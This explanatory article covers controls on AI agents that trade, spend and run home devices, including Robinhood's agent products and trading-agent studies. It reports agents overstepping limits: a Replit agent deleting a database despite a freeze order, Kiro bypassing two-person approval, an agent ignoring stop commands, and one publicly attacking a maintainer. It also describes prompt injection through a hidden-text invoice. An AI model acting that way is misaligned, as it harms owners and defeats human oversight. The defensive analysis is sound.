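# Limits on AI agents that manage personal finances and home systems

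## What does it mean to let an AI agent run your money and your home?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to take actions through software tools on a person's behalf. With access to a brokerage account, for example, an agent can sell shares as well as answer questions about them. Ordinary customers can now let agents trade, make purchases and operate devices in their homes. An agent's owner is the person whose money, home or car it acts on, and its delegated authority is the set of actions the owner has allowed. The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) points out that people can ignore a chatbot's poor recommendation, but an agent that misunderstands them may have spent the money before they realise it.

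Households automated their bills and heating long before AI agents existed. A standing order pays a fixed sum to a fixed payee on a fixed date. A robo-adviser, an online service that invests a client's money in a preset mix of funds, buys and sells to keep the mix on target. A programmed thermostat follows a timetable. All three follow rules written in advance, so anyone who reads the rules can predict roughly what will happen. The owner of an AI agent gives it a goal and leaves the steps open. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as directing their own processes and tool use. This lets an agent handle cases nobody foresaw, but it also means nobody can list in advance everything the agent will do.

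A hypothetical household owns shares worth $40,000 that it bought for $25,000, so it has an unrealised gain of $15,000. It has put another $10,000 into an agent account, which is funded separately and is the only account in which its agent may trade or spend. The house has a heat pump, a home battery and an electric car with a 60 kWh battery. This household is taking more risk than some official guidance allows. Three Singapore government agencies recommend that people give personal agents no access to banking accounts at all, according to CNA's *What’s an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?*

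### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a program around it, usually called a harness, that carries out the actions specified in the text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the model and harness work together in Codex, a coding agent, and the cycle is the same for an agent that controls a car charger.

Suppose the owner types, "Charge the car to 80 per cent by seven, as cheaply as you can." The harness sends this to the model with a description of the available tools. The model returns a request to read the car's battery level. The harness runs the query, adds the result, "50 per cent", to the text and sends it all back to the model. The model then returns a request for tonight's electricity prices, which the harness also fetches and adds. Next, the model returns a request for a charging session from 1 a.m. to supply the missing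 18 kWh (30 per cent of the 60 kWh battery). According to OpenAI's description, the cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool request. Here, the message might simply say that the car will be ready by seven.

The owner may see only the first and last lines of this exchange. The model receives the owner's words, the price table and anything else the agent has retrieved as one body of text, so a stranger who can add words to that text may be able to steer the agent. The harness also sits between the model's request and the action, so somebody can add a check there. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* treats an agent's behaviour as the product of the model, the harness, the tools and the environment together, and warns that a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undermine a well-trained model.

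An agent's ability to act doesn't settle how much it may do. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) argues that research such as ReAct, an influential method for interleaving a model's reasoning with actions, explains why agents can act but not how an agent's proposal gains narrowly limited financial authority. That authority has to come from the connection and the permissions attached to it.

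### Connections and permissions

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares to a USB-C port, which lets one kind of plug work with many devices. A broker that supports MCP runs a server that offers a list of tools, such as "show holdings" or "place order". The agent's software fetches the list and calls a tool by name. The announcement of the standard's July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a sample request that calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters". An order to sell shares would have much the same form, with a company and a quantity instead of a search query.

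Two features of that version of MCP affect the owner's control. Each request's header now includes the tool's name, so a gateway can refuse "place order" without opening the message. A tool can also stop partway and return a request for user input, such as a confirmation. The broker can use this to build an approval step, where an action waits until the owner confirms it, but MCP doesn't supply that step itself.

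The permission usually takes the form of a token. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes how MCP relies on OAuth, an established standard for letting one program use an account held with another. The owner signs in with the broker and agrees to certain kinds of access, and the broker's authorization server then issues the token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a token as a string representing that grant. The agent presents the token with its requests and never needs the owner's password. The server often issues both an access token that expires soon and a refresh token, which the agent's software uses to obtain new access tokens. Tabata notes that agents may continue operating long after the user's initial interaction. A permission given in March may therefore still work in October.

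The owner can revoke the agent's permission, but this does not always take effect at once. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that some servers may learn of a revocation later than others, and that if a service cannot revoke access tokens, the current one keeps working after its refresh token is revoked. Suppose a broker that cannot revoke access tokens issues ones that last an hour. If the agent obtains one at 10:00 and the owner revokes the refresh token at 10:05, the agent could go on trading until 11:00. Revocation also does not reverse trades the broker has already carried out.

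Home systems work similarly. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an experimental agent on Home Assistant, a home-automation platform. The user can grant and withdraw the agent's access instantly. The researchers wrote the agent's tools by hand to reduce the number of undesirable things it could do if confused or misled. They prudently kept critical devices out of the test home, so the experiment gives little guidance on front-door locks.

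### Four levels of authority

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch. The four levels in Han's *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) are easier to apply to money and household devices. At these levels, the agent assists by providing information, recommends, acts with approval or acts autonomously.

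| Level | Shares | Heating | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Reports that the $40,000 holding includes a $15,000 gain | Reports that electricity will be dearest at 6 p.m. | Reports that the battery is half full |
| Recommend | Suggests selling $4,000 of shares | Suggests warming the house at 3 p.m. | Suggests charging after midnight |
| Act with approval | Prepares the sale and submits it once the owner confirms | Prepares a new schedule and applies it once the owner confirms | Prepares a charging plan and starts it once the owner confirms |
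| Act alone | Buys and sells in the agent account | Changes the temperature as prices move | Starts and stops charging as prices move |

The same model can be used in every row. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from both the agent's capability and the range of tools it can use. An agent that can adjust only the thermostat, but does so all winter without asking, has a great deal of autonomy and very few tools. An agent that can use every account and device in the household, but waits for confirmation each time, has many tools and little autonomy. An owner can therefore choose the level of autonomy and the range of tools separately, and can choose differently for each device.

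Owners should probably grant permissions more specific than access to "the home". *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) arranges permissions as a tree, with changing the thermostat under device control and unlocking a door on a separate branch for physical security. An owner who ticks a single box marked "smart home" gives the agent permission to do both.

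A lower level of autonomy does not by itself make an agent safe. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind at both low and high autonomy, though in different forms. An agent that only informs can still report a wrong price, and the owner can still sell because of it, but the owner has a chance to check the figure before selling.

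### Notice, stop, undo

Most writing on AI and loss of control concerns humanity as a whole and systems far more capable than any household agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, individuals can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence. The definition is sound but too general to apply to a thermostat. For a household, it is more useful to ask whether the owner can notice what the agent does, stop it, and undo it. An owner who can do none of these for a given action has lost control of it, and one who can do only one or two has lost some control. Chin and colleagues likewise insist that control is not all or nothing.

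The three tests closely follow the evidence. Wang and colleagues concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how the agent is deployed, not only on the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the mechanism for stopping an agent must work outside the agent's own reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with it. Typing "stop" into the chat does not meet that condition. In one of the incidents, a Meta employee noticed at once when an agent began deleting her email, but her repeated stop commands had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

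Suppose the household's agent sells $4,000 of the older shares. The owner will notice if the broker sends a confirmation, but can stop the sale only before the order goes through, which may take seconds for a widely traded share. The owner can partly undo the sale by buying the shares back, but if the price has risen by 2 per cent, this costs $80 more. The sale also realises a gain of $1,500 (three-eighths of the sale value, the same proportion as in the whole holding), and buying the shares back does not generally cancel any tax due on that gain.

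A cryptocurrency transfer is much harder to undo. In a case that Wang and colleagues include, an attacker reached the dashboard of a trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make the agent move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet, and no bank can reverse a confirmed blockchain transfer. Unless the recipient returns the money, the transfer fails all three tests.

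A mistaken thermostat change usually does little harm if somebody is home to notice it and turn the dial back. A heat pump that draws 2 kW for five needless hours uses 10 kWh, which costs $3 at 30 cents per kWh. But if the agent turns the heating off in January while the family is abroad, a pipe can freeze and burst before anyone notices, and turning the heating back on will not repair it.

The unlocked door is a hard case for the undo test. The owner can lock it again in a second, if the lock reports its state or somebody tries the handle, but that does not bring back anything a burglar took in the meantime. The test therefore has to cover an action's consequences as well as the device's setting.

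### Why an agent goes wrong

The tests measure how bad the owner's position is, but not what caused it. Sometimes the agent just makes a mistake. A journalist asked Operator, an agent made by OpenAI, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. In many of the incidents that Wang and colleagues report, the agent misread an ordinary request, with no adversary or unsafe instruction involved.

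In other cases an outsider misleads the agent, usually through prompt injection. The outsider plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. CNA gives the example of an invoice containing an instruction in white text, invisible to a person, to send the payment elsewhere.

An agent may also pursue a goal that its owner never set. This is the hardest cause to establish, because incident reports record what an agent did, and its goal can only be inferred from that. Wang and colleagues classify by observable evidence for this reason. Their most suggestive case is a coding agent whose task was only to contribute code. After a volunteer maintainer rejected its contribution, it researched him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. In a less clear case, an Anthropic agent running an office vending business went from trying to make a profit to giving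 stock away, until the venture went broke. The researchers call this goal drift, but customers had talked the agent into the discounts, so one could equally say that outsiders misled it.

An owner who finds $600 missing may not be able to tell whether the agent misread an instruction, paid a forged invoice, or disregarded what it was told. Each cause needs a different remedy. Clearer instructions help against misreadings, but they do little against a forged invoice and nothing against an agent that disregards instructions.

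### Hard and soft limits

A soft limit is an instruction from the owner to the agent, such as "never spend more than $500 on one purchase", and it holds only if the agent follows it. A hard limit is one that the broker, bank or device enforces and that the agent cannot change. For example, a payment system might decline any purchase above $500. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. A coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's production database even though the company's founder had explicitly told it to freeze all changes.

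Ordinary language is also poorly suited to setting limits, even when the agent is obedient. In an example from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the instruction "Handle my travel" sets no spending ceiling and leaves unclear whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. The paper proposes that software translate such wishes into enforceable terms that specify accounts, permitted operations, and limits on value and time. *Position* (2026) likewise calls for controls that operators can enforce while the agent runs, such as blocking a prohibited tool call, rather than controls that training only encourages. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) argues for preventing breaches rather than compensating for them afterwards, because compensation cannot undo every harm, as the stolen ether and the unlocked door both show.

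A hard limit caps losses whatever their cause. If the household's agent can reach only the agent account, and the broker does not let that account borrow or take on other liabilities, then an error, a forged invoice or a goal the household did not intend can cost at most the $10,000 in it. The agent cannot touch the $40,000 of older shares.

A limit on an agent is hard only if the agent cannot change or bypass it. Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A household creates the same problem when the owner gives the agent their own login. The broker cannot tell the agent from the owner, so the agent can raise any limit that the owner can raise in the app.

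Hard limits can also block legitimate payments and miss harmful ones. A ceiling of $500 per purchase blocks a $600 payment to a plumber as well as one to a fraudster, and on its own it would allow twenty bad purchases of $499, for a total of $9,980.

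## What can an AI agent do in a brokerage account today?

Robinhood, an American online broker with about 29 million customers, offers an arrangement much like the hypothetical household's, in which the agent uses a separate account. In May 2026 it began letting customers connect an outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, through its own MCP server. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced a second option, Robinhood Agents, which work inside its app and need no technical setup.

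Sources differ on when the second option became available. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that all customers would have access that week, while Robinhood's announcement of the same day said it would be available "soon" to eligible US customers. By the end of October, Robinhood's product page for the feature, *Put institutional power to work*, invited customers to start in the mobile app.

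To connect an outside agent, the owner adds the address of Robinhood's server to the agent's software, signs in to Robinhood on a desktop computer, and opens and funds the new account. With the in-app version, the owner names the agent, opens the account and picks a model. In a demonstration Roberts saw, the choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In both versions, another company makes the model, and Robinhood supplies the account and the trading tools.

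### One order, from instruction to execution

If the household connects Claude from outside and types "Buy $200 of Ford stock", Roberts's example of a simple trade, Claude can act on it only through the tools that Robinhood's server offers. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten of these tools in June 2026. Seven look up information, one simulates an order, and two place or cancel orders.

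The agent might start by using the search tool to match "Ford" to the right ticker symbol. It then lists the household's accounts to find the one it may trade in, and checks how much cash is available there. The quote tool returns a price, say $12. At that price $200 buys 16 2/3 shares, so the agent uses another tool to check whether Robinhood offers fractional shares of Ford. If it doesn't, the agent must choose between 16 shares for $192 and 17 for $204, and the household's instruction doesn't specify which.

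Next, the agent can send the order to the simulation tool, which returns any warnings without buying anything. If the household has asked to see orders first, the agent shows the details and waits. It then calls the tool that places the order. Once Robinhood receives the order, it appears in the account's activity list. The agent can still cancel it until the trade goes through, when the owner gets a phone notification.

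The model determines the sequence of steps, and another run might skip one. Robinhood's help page lists simulating an order and placing one as separate tools, and doesn't describe the simulation as a requirement for placing the order. At the launch in May, Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". The help page also warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if its owner has told it not to ask. The preview is a soft limit because the owner sees it only if the agent shows it.

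### What the agent can see and trade

The agent can trade only in the separate account. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, however, a connected agent can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of every account the owner holds with the broker. If the household keeps its $40,000 of older shares at Robinhood, the agent can see what they are and that they cost $25,000, but it cannot sell them.

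The wide view is useful because an agent that can see only a fifth of a portfolio will give its owner a poor answer about the portfolio's risks. But the data also goes to the company that runs the outside agent, and according to Robinhood's disclosures, that company's terms govern the data from then on. A household that wants to keep its main holding private would have to keep it at another broker.

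Robinhood has more influence over the supplier of the model in its own app. Its *AI Agent Agreement*, which it wrote for employees who tested the in-app agent before release, describes a contract that bars the supplier from training models on the testers' data. Customers' terms may differ on this or any other point in the agreement.

Robinhood at first let agents trade only shares. It has since added cryptocurrency and options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price up to a certain date. Finder, a comparison site that earns referral fees from some of the companies it covers, listed the remaining exclusions in November. Agents could not place options orders that combine several contracts, or trade futures or event contracts, which pay out depending on whether something happens. They could buy and sell cryptocurrency in most states, though not in New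 York. They could not transfer it, lend it or stake it (lock it up to earn a return).

The range of assets an agent can trade affects how quickly it can lose the money in its account. Suppose a share trades at $50, and the right to buy it for $55 at any time in the next month costs $1. With $10,000, the household's agent could buy 200 shares or options on 10,000 shares. If the price is $52 at the end of the month, the shares will have gained $400, but the options will have expired worthless and lost the whole $10,000, even though the agent was right that the price would rise.

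The household's $10,000 limit on losses also depends on using an account that cannot borrow. The employees' agreement allowed for agent accounts with margin (money lent by the broker) and warned that testers who used it could lose more than they had put in. If customers can open the same kind of account, the household should choose one without margin.

None of the ten tools on the June list could move cash out of the account, so an outsider who gained influence over the agent could make it trade badly but could not use those tools to send the money elsewhere, the way the thief of the 55.5 ether did. But Robinhood has said it will add more tools, so an owner should check the current list before relying on this limit.

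### Approval, size limits and the off switch

In the in-app version, approval is on by default according to both the announcement and the product page, although Roberts describes it as something users can opt for. Robinhood shows the setting during setup, and the owner can change it at any time. The employees' agreement describes the setting as a property of the account, which suggests that Robinhood's software, rather than the model, enforces it. If so, it is a hard limit as long as the owner leaves it on and the agent cannot turn it off.

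Outside agents have had weaker protection. Finder reported in November that Robinhood was still extending trade approvals to them and that some customers did not yet have the setting. For more than five months, some customers have therefore been able to give an outside agent money to trade with no approval step except the one the agent provides. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, had already named agents that act without human approval as a risk in its 2026 oversight report. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA recommends that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and work out where people need to oversee them.

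Robinhood's limits on trade size are less clear. Roberts reports that users can cap how much the agent trades at a time. Robinhood's announcement mentions limits that the owner sets, but its passage on safety controls covers only the separate account and the approval setting. The household should find out whether the cap is a hard or soft limit before depending on it.

The owner can disconnect an agent with one tap, but Robinhood warns in its disclosures that strategies run by AI can move quickly and be hard to monitor or stop in real time. Under the employees' agreement, pausing the agent prevented new orders but did not cancel orders Robinhood had already received.

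Robinhood's support staff can compare what an owner asked for with what the agent did, which should help settle disputes. This won't prevent many disputes, because the company does not monitor or audit outside agents. Its terms leave the customer responsible for the agents' trades.

### What Loops would add

A Loop is an instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly. Robinhood's examples include checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold, and looking for opportunities overnight. The product page still described Loops as "coming soon" at the end of October, and Finder did the same in November.

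Brokers have long offered orders that take effect only when a share reaches a set price, such as an order to buy if it falls to $45. In a Loop, the model would instead run again each time, and might decide differently because it had read different news.

Even simple instructions can be ambiguous. Robinhood suggests that an owner might tell an agent to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls by 2 per cent or more in a day. If the stock falls 2 per cent in the morning, recovers by noon and falls 2 per cent again in the afternoon, the agent has to decide whether to buy once or twice. The owner could answer that if present, but a Loop is meant to run when the owner is away.

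The employees who tested the in-app agent had a similar feature, called automations, which could run as often as once a minute and place one or more trades each time. An automation that spent $25 a minute would use up the household's $10,000 in 400 minutes, or 6 hours and 40 minutes. If approval was turned on, the owner would receive 400 requests in that time; otherwise, the automation would run until the owner paused or deleted it, or the money ran out.

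Constant trading also has running costs. Robinhood is offering GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026 and charges for other models by how much text they process. Its executives told Roberts that the cost of most transactions would be negligible, but he points out that it may not be for strategies that need a lot of research. Robinhood also sells data subscriptions for agents at $5 to $30 a month. The most expensive costs $360 a year, so an agent with $10,000 would have to earn an extra 3.6 per cent a year to cover it.

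### Payment cards for agents

Robinhood also lets an outside agent spend with a virtual version of the owner's Robinhood credit card. The agent can use it to book a flight or a restaurant table, but never receives the real card number. The card has its own MCP server, so an owner can give an agent access to the card or to trading without giving it both.

Robinhood's help page *Agentic Credit Card* describes two settings, approval of each purchase and a monthly limit. The owner has to turn on approval for the card, while the in-app trading agent has it on by default. This difference is hard to justify, because some purchases, such as a non-refundable ticket, are harder to undo than a small trade in a widely held share.

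If the household sets the card's monthly limit at $500 and the limit resets on the first of the month, a faulty agent could spend $1,000 in two days, with $500 on 31 January and $500 on 1 February. Because the card draws on credit, these purchases add to whatever the agent loses in its $10,000 account. With the card, the agent's losses are no longer confined to that account.

| | Outside trading agent | Robinhood Agents | Agentic credit card |
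|---|---|---|---|
| Where the money comes from | Separate account | Separate account | The owner's credit |
| Approval by the owner | Still reaching customers in November | On by default | Off unless the owner chooses it |
| Limit on size | Account balance, if there is no margin | The same, plus a limit per trade according to Roberts | Monthly limit |
| What the agent can buy | Shares, options and cryptocurrency | The same; Finder gives one list for both | Goods and services |

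### Other brokers and general assistants

Robinhood's rivals differ mainly in whose agent the customer uses. Webull, like Robinhood, lets customers bring their own. According to Finder, Webull supports a wider range of assets than Robinhood, including futures and event contracts, and offers the service to every American client. Roberts lists eToro, Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as also accepting outside agents through MCP, but Finder groups Public with SoFi as brokers that keep the AI inside their own apps.

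A broker that supplies its own agent chooses the models and the harness, and can show an approval screen before every order. A broker that accepts outside agents receives tool requests from software it did not write, so it can guarantee a limit only by enforcing it when a request arrives. Robinhood confines the agent to a separate account, but other brokers that support MCP may not.

SoFi's Composer gives the software less freedom because it executes strategies that the customer has defined and reviewed in advance. In this respect it is closer to a robo-adviser than to an agent. Finder suggests it for more cautious investors, though it can still carry out a bad strategy that the customer has reviewed.

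General assistants can read financial data, suggest what to do and in some cases trade, depending on how the owner connects them. The Decoder reported in May that ChatGPT users could link their financial data and ask for analysis, but that ChatGPT could not make transactions or trade shares through that feature. Robinhood's help page, however, has instructions for connecting ChatGPT to its trading server, which lets it place orders. The risk to a household that uses ChatGPT for its finances therefore depends largely on which connection it has set up. With only the linked data, ChatGPT might advise selling $4,000 of shares, but the household would have to place the order itself. Through Robinhood's server, ChatGPT could also sell shares, but only those in the agent account.

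### How many people use trading agents

All the published figures on the use of Robinhood's agents come from Robinhood itself. The Information reported the company's count of more than 70,000 agent accounts in early July. In its second-quarter results, which Mondo Visione published, Robinhood reported that nearly 100,000 customers had such accounts, with combined assets of over $100 million. It announced in September that more than 150,000 customers had them, and Finder later cited a Robinhood figure of about 200,000.

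This is fast growth from a small base. The September figure is about half of one per cent of Robinhood's customers, and it counts accounts opened, so it may include some that were tried once and abandoned. The second-quarter figures average roughly $1,000 per customer, a tenth of what the hypothetical household has put in. Most of these customers seem to be experimenting with money they could afford to lose, although the average may include a few very large accounts.

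Finder also cites more than $1.6 billion of trading by agents, or about $8,000 per customer. The total counts every trade, so an agent that trades the same $1,000 eight times adds $8,000 to it. It doesn't measure customers' wealth or show whether the trades made money.

Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Nearly all of those uses must be agents checking prices, balances and orders, though Roberts writes that agents are transacting on the platform that often. Looking up a price counts as using a tool, and the Ford purchase described above took seven tool calls to produce one trade. If agents made 30 million trades a day, the entire $1.6 billion would cover a single day's trading at about $53 a trade, but Robinhood's agents had been trading for months.

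## How can an agent lose its owner's money when nobody attacks it?

An agent can give money away, sell at a bad moment or trade an account down to very little even when no thief is involved. On 22 February 2026, a cryptocurrency trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip a stranger about $300 but sent him its whole holding of one token. In a post about the mistake, reported by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, the agent put the holding's value at a quarter of a million dollars.

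### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent on OpenClaw, a framework for running personal agents, and gave it a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and put 5 per cent of the supply, about 52 million tokens, into the wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money in replies to its posts on X.

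In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) traces the loss to a crash. A tool request contained a name of more than 200 characters, and the model's provider rejected the conversation from then on, so Pash had to start a new one. The agent still had the files describing its character and tools, but it lost its record of what the wallet held, which existed only in the old conversation. Pash told the agent to catch up from its past messages, which showed the habit of tipping but not the 52 million tokens in the wallet.

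A user then asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana blockchain's currency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR, looked up its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens it held for the new purchase, and sent them.

The agent miscalculated how much it had bought because it checked only its balance after the purchase and didn't subtract the balance from before. It could still have caught the error from the price. At the valuation most reports used, $300 bought about 36,000 tokens, and the balance was more than a thousand times that. A hard limit on the size of each transfer would have stopped the payment.

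Pash puts the loss at $450,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, both put it at $441,000. These figures multiply the number of tokens by the latest price, but nobody could have sold 5 per cent of the supply at that price in an afternoon. According to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000.

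Anyone can check the transfer on the blockchain, but the $50,000 starting sum, the $300,000 or more left in the wallet afterwards and the whole story of the crash come only from Pash. Some traders wondered whether the transfer was a publicity stunt, and the attention did bring trading fees into the wallet. Still, his account is detailed and plausible. It doesn't quite fit the OECD's title, because he says the agent understood the request well enough but miscounted its tokens.

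The case also shows that a separate account gives limited protection, because the account may come to hold much more than the owner put in. If the household's agent account grows from $10,000 to $15,000, the household can lose all $15,000 unless it moves the profit out.

### Ambiguous instructions and bad targets

An agent can also lose money when its arithmetic is correct but its owner's instruction is ambiguous. Suppose the household tells its agent to "avoid losses over 5 per cent" on the older shares, which cost $25,000 and are now worth $40,000. If the agent measures the loss from the purchase price, it will sell when the holding falls to $23,750, about 41 per cent below today's value. If it measures from today's value, it will sell at $38,000. The agent could also measure from the highest value reached, or apply the rule to each company separately and sell one after a bad week while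 the holding as a whole is up. A human adviser would probably ask which the household meant, but an agent might pick one without asking.

An agent can lose money by pursuing a target that is clear but badly chosen. Pash reportedly asked Lobstar Wilde to turn $50,000 into $1 million. A household might ask its agent to turn $10,000 into $20,000 by the end of the year. An index fund has almost no chance of doubling in a few months, so an agent that pursued the target literally would prefer a bet with a 40% chance of doubling the money and a 60% chance of losing it all. On average, that bet would leave the household with $8,000, which is $2,000 less than it started with.

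Agents seem to follow such instructions closely. Lopez Lira, in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market and found that the agents' trading was very sensitive to their instructions, which they kept following while responding to prices and dividends. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed past markets to agents and added a rule to the prompt of GPT-5.6 Luna, a mid-size OpenAI model, telling it to hold 30 per cent cash when markets looked uncertain or risky. Across six comparisons, the rule cut the share of the account in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. An agent may carry out an owner's foolish rule as reliably as a sensible one.

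### A sale at $38,000

Suppose the household lets the agent manage the older shares, and the agent measures the 5 per cent from today's value. The shares fall to $38,000, the agent sells them all, and a week later they are worth $40,000 again. The household has $38,000 in cash, $2,000 less than it would have if the agent had done nothing.

The sale also produces a taxable gain of $13,000, because the household paid $25,000 for the shares and sold them for $38,000. The tax rate depends on the country, the household's income and how long it has held the shares. At an assumed rate of 15 per cent, the tax is $1,950. If the household sets that aside and buys back shares with the rest, it ends up with $36,050 of shares.

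| | Agent does nothing | Agent sells and household buys back |
|---|---|---|
| Shares after the recovery | $40,000 | $36,050 |
| Tax due now | $0 | $1,950 |
| Tax if the household later sells at the recovered price | $2,250 | $0 |
| Left after all tax | $37,750 | $36,050 |

The household is less than $3,950 worse off, because it would have owed most of the tax eventually. If it sold everything at the recovered price, it would be $1,700 worse off, which is the $2,000 lost less $300 of tax on a gain it no longer has. But a household that meant to hold the shares for years has also lost the use of the $1,950 paid in tax. At 5 per cent a year, that sum would have earned about $1,226 over ten years, before tax.

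If the shares had kept falling to $30,000, the same sale would have saved $8,000. A rule that sells after a fall does so whether or not the fall would have continued, but an owner who could not bear the larger loss might reasonably accept the smaller one.

The agents in Wang's study sold in a slump even though no rule required it. In the replay of the 2020 pandemic crash, they had 69 per cent of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February and 14 per cent at its low on 23 March. Falling prices alone would have reduced the share only to about 60 per cent, so selling accounts for most of the drop. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, the agents had only 42 per cent in stocks.

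### What happened when models traded

Public contests give some idea of whether trading agents make money. The AI lab Nof1 ran one, Alpha Arena, in autumn 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how six leading models each got $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, with no human intervention. The models received numerical market data but no news, and they traded perpetual futures. These contracts follow a coin's price, have no expiry date, and let the holder bet on a rise or a fall, often with borrowed money.

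The first season lasted a little over two weeks and ended on 3 November. ForkLog (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, DeepSeek with $10,489, and the other four with between $4,126 and $5,799. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* gives different balances for the other four, from $3,733 to $6,919. By either set of figures, the six together lost nearly 30 per cent of their $60,000.

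Part of the loss came from poor strategies carried out quickly. Nof1 found that trading costs dominated the results of early runs, because the models traded too often and took small gains that fees wiped out. An agent can also keep doing this around the clock, while a person has to sleep. Benzinga counted 238 trades by Google's Gemini and 38 by Anthropic's Claude. If every trade moved the whole balance and cost 0.1 per cent of it, 238 trades would use up about 21 per cent of the account and 38 trades less than 4 per cent, even if prices never moved. Claude still lost at least $3,081 despite trading less.

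The two winners don't prove much either. About a week before the end, both had more than doubled their money. In a personal blog post, *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated random trading in the same coins, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. About 10 per cent of the simulations did as well as the best model had done at that point in the contest. The market then turned, and the winners lost most of their gains. In the next season, ForkLog reported, Grok 4.2 was the only model still in profit on 8 December. An earlier Grok had lost around half its money in the first season.

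Trials with ordinary shares are more relevant to the household, and some have been more favourable. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live test of several agent designs, found that agents could trade profitably and often beat buying and holding. But the results varied a lot. On Tesla shares, one design lost 38.72 per cent with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.91 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A less favourable trial gave each agent $10,000 of simulated money and let it trade American shares and funds every hour from 19 November 2025. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this trial that models' skill at explaining finance does not guarantee that they can trade profitably. This matters to owners because they will usually see a fluent explanation of a trade.

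Wang's study is the broadest, with 91 runs of six models over three periods. The models had $100,000 of simulated money and chose among 56 large American companies after every fifth trading day, with realistic costs. The table compares the models' average percentage returns, in runs that hid company names and dates, with those of a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

| | 2 January to 11 November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
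|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | −5.3 | +16.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | +10.6 |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |

In 2026 the household's $10,000 would have become $11,210 in the index fund and $10,810 with the best model, before any charge for running the model. The models beat the index in 2022, largely because they held an average of more than half their money in cash, which anyone can do without an agent. The trend-following rule's huge gain in 2020 was partly due to the choice of companies, all of which remained large afterward.

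Wang then looked for alpha, the return left after subtracting what the market and common investment styles would have earned. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3 per cent a year. The models' trades did about as well as trades in a random company from the same sector on the same day. The five models that traded regularly all favoured companies with good news, but good news had almost no relation to the next week's returns. Two of the models earned about as much when Wang took the headlines away.

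### How far to trust a short trial

In Wang's study, two runs of the same model over the same period with the same instructions ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A household that tried two agents for a year and kept the winner could easily be choosing the one that got lucky.

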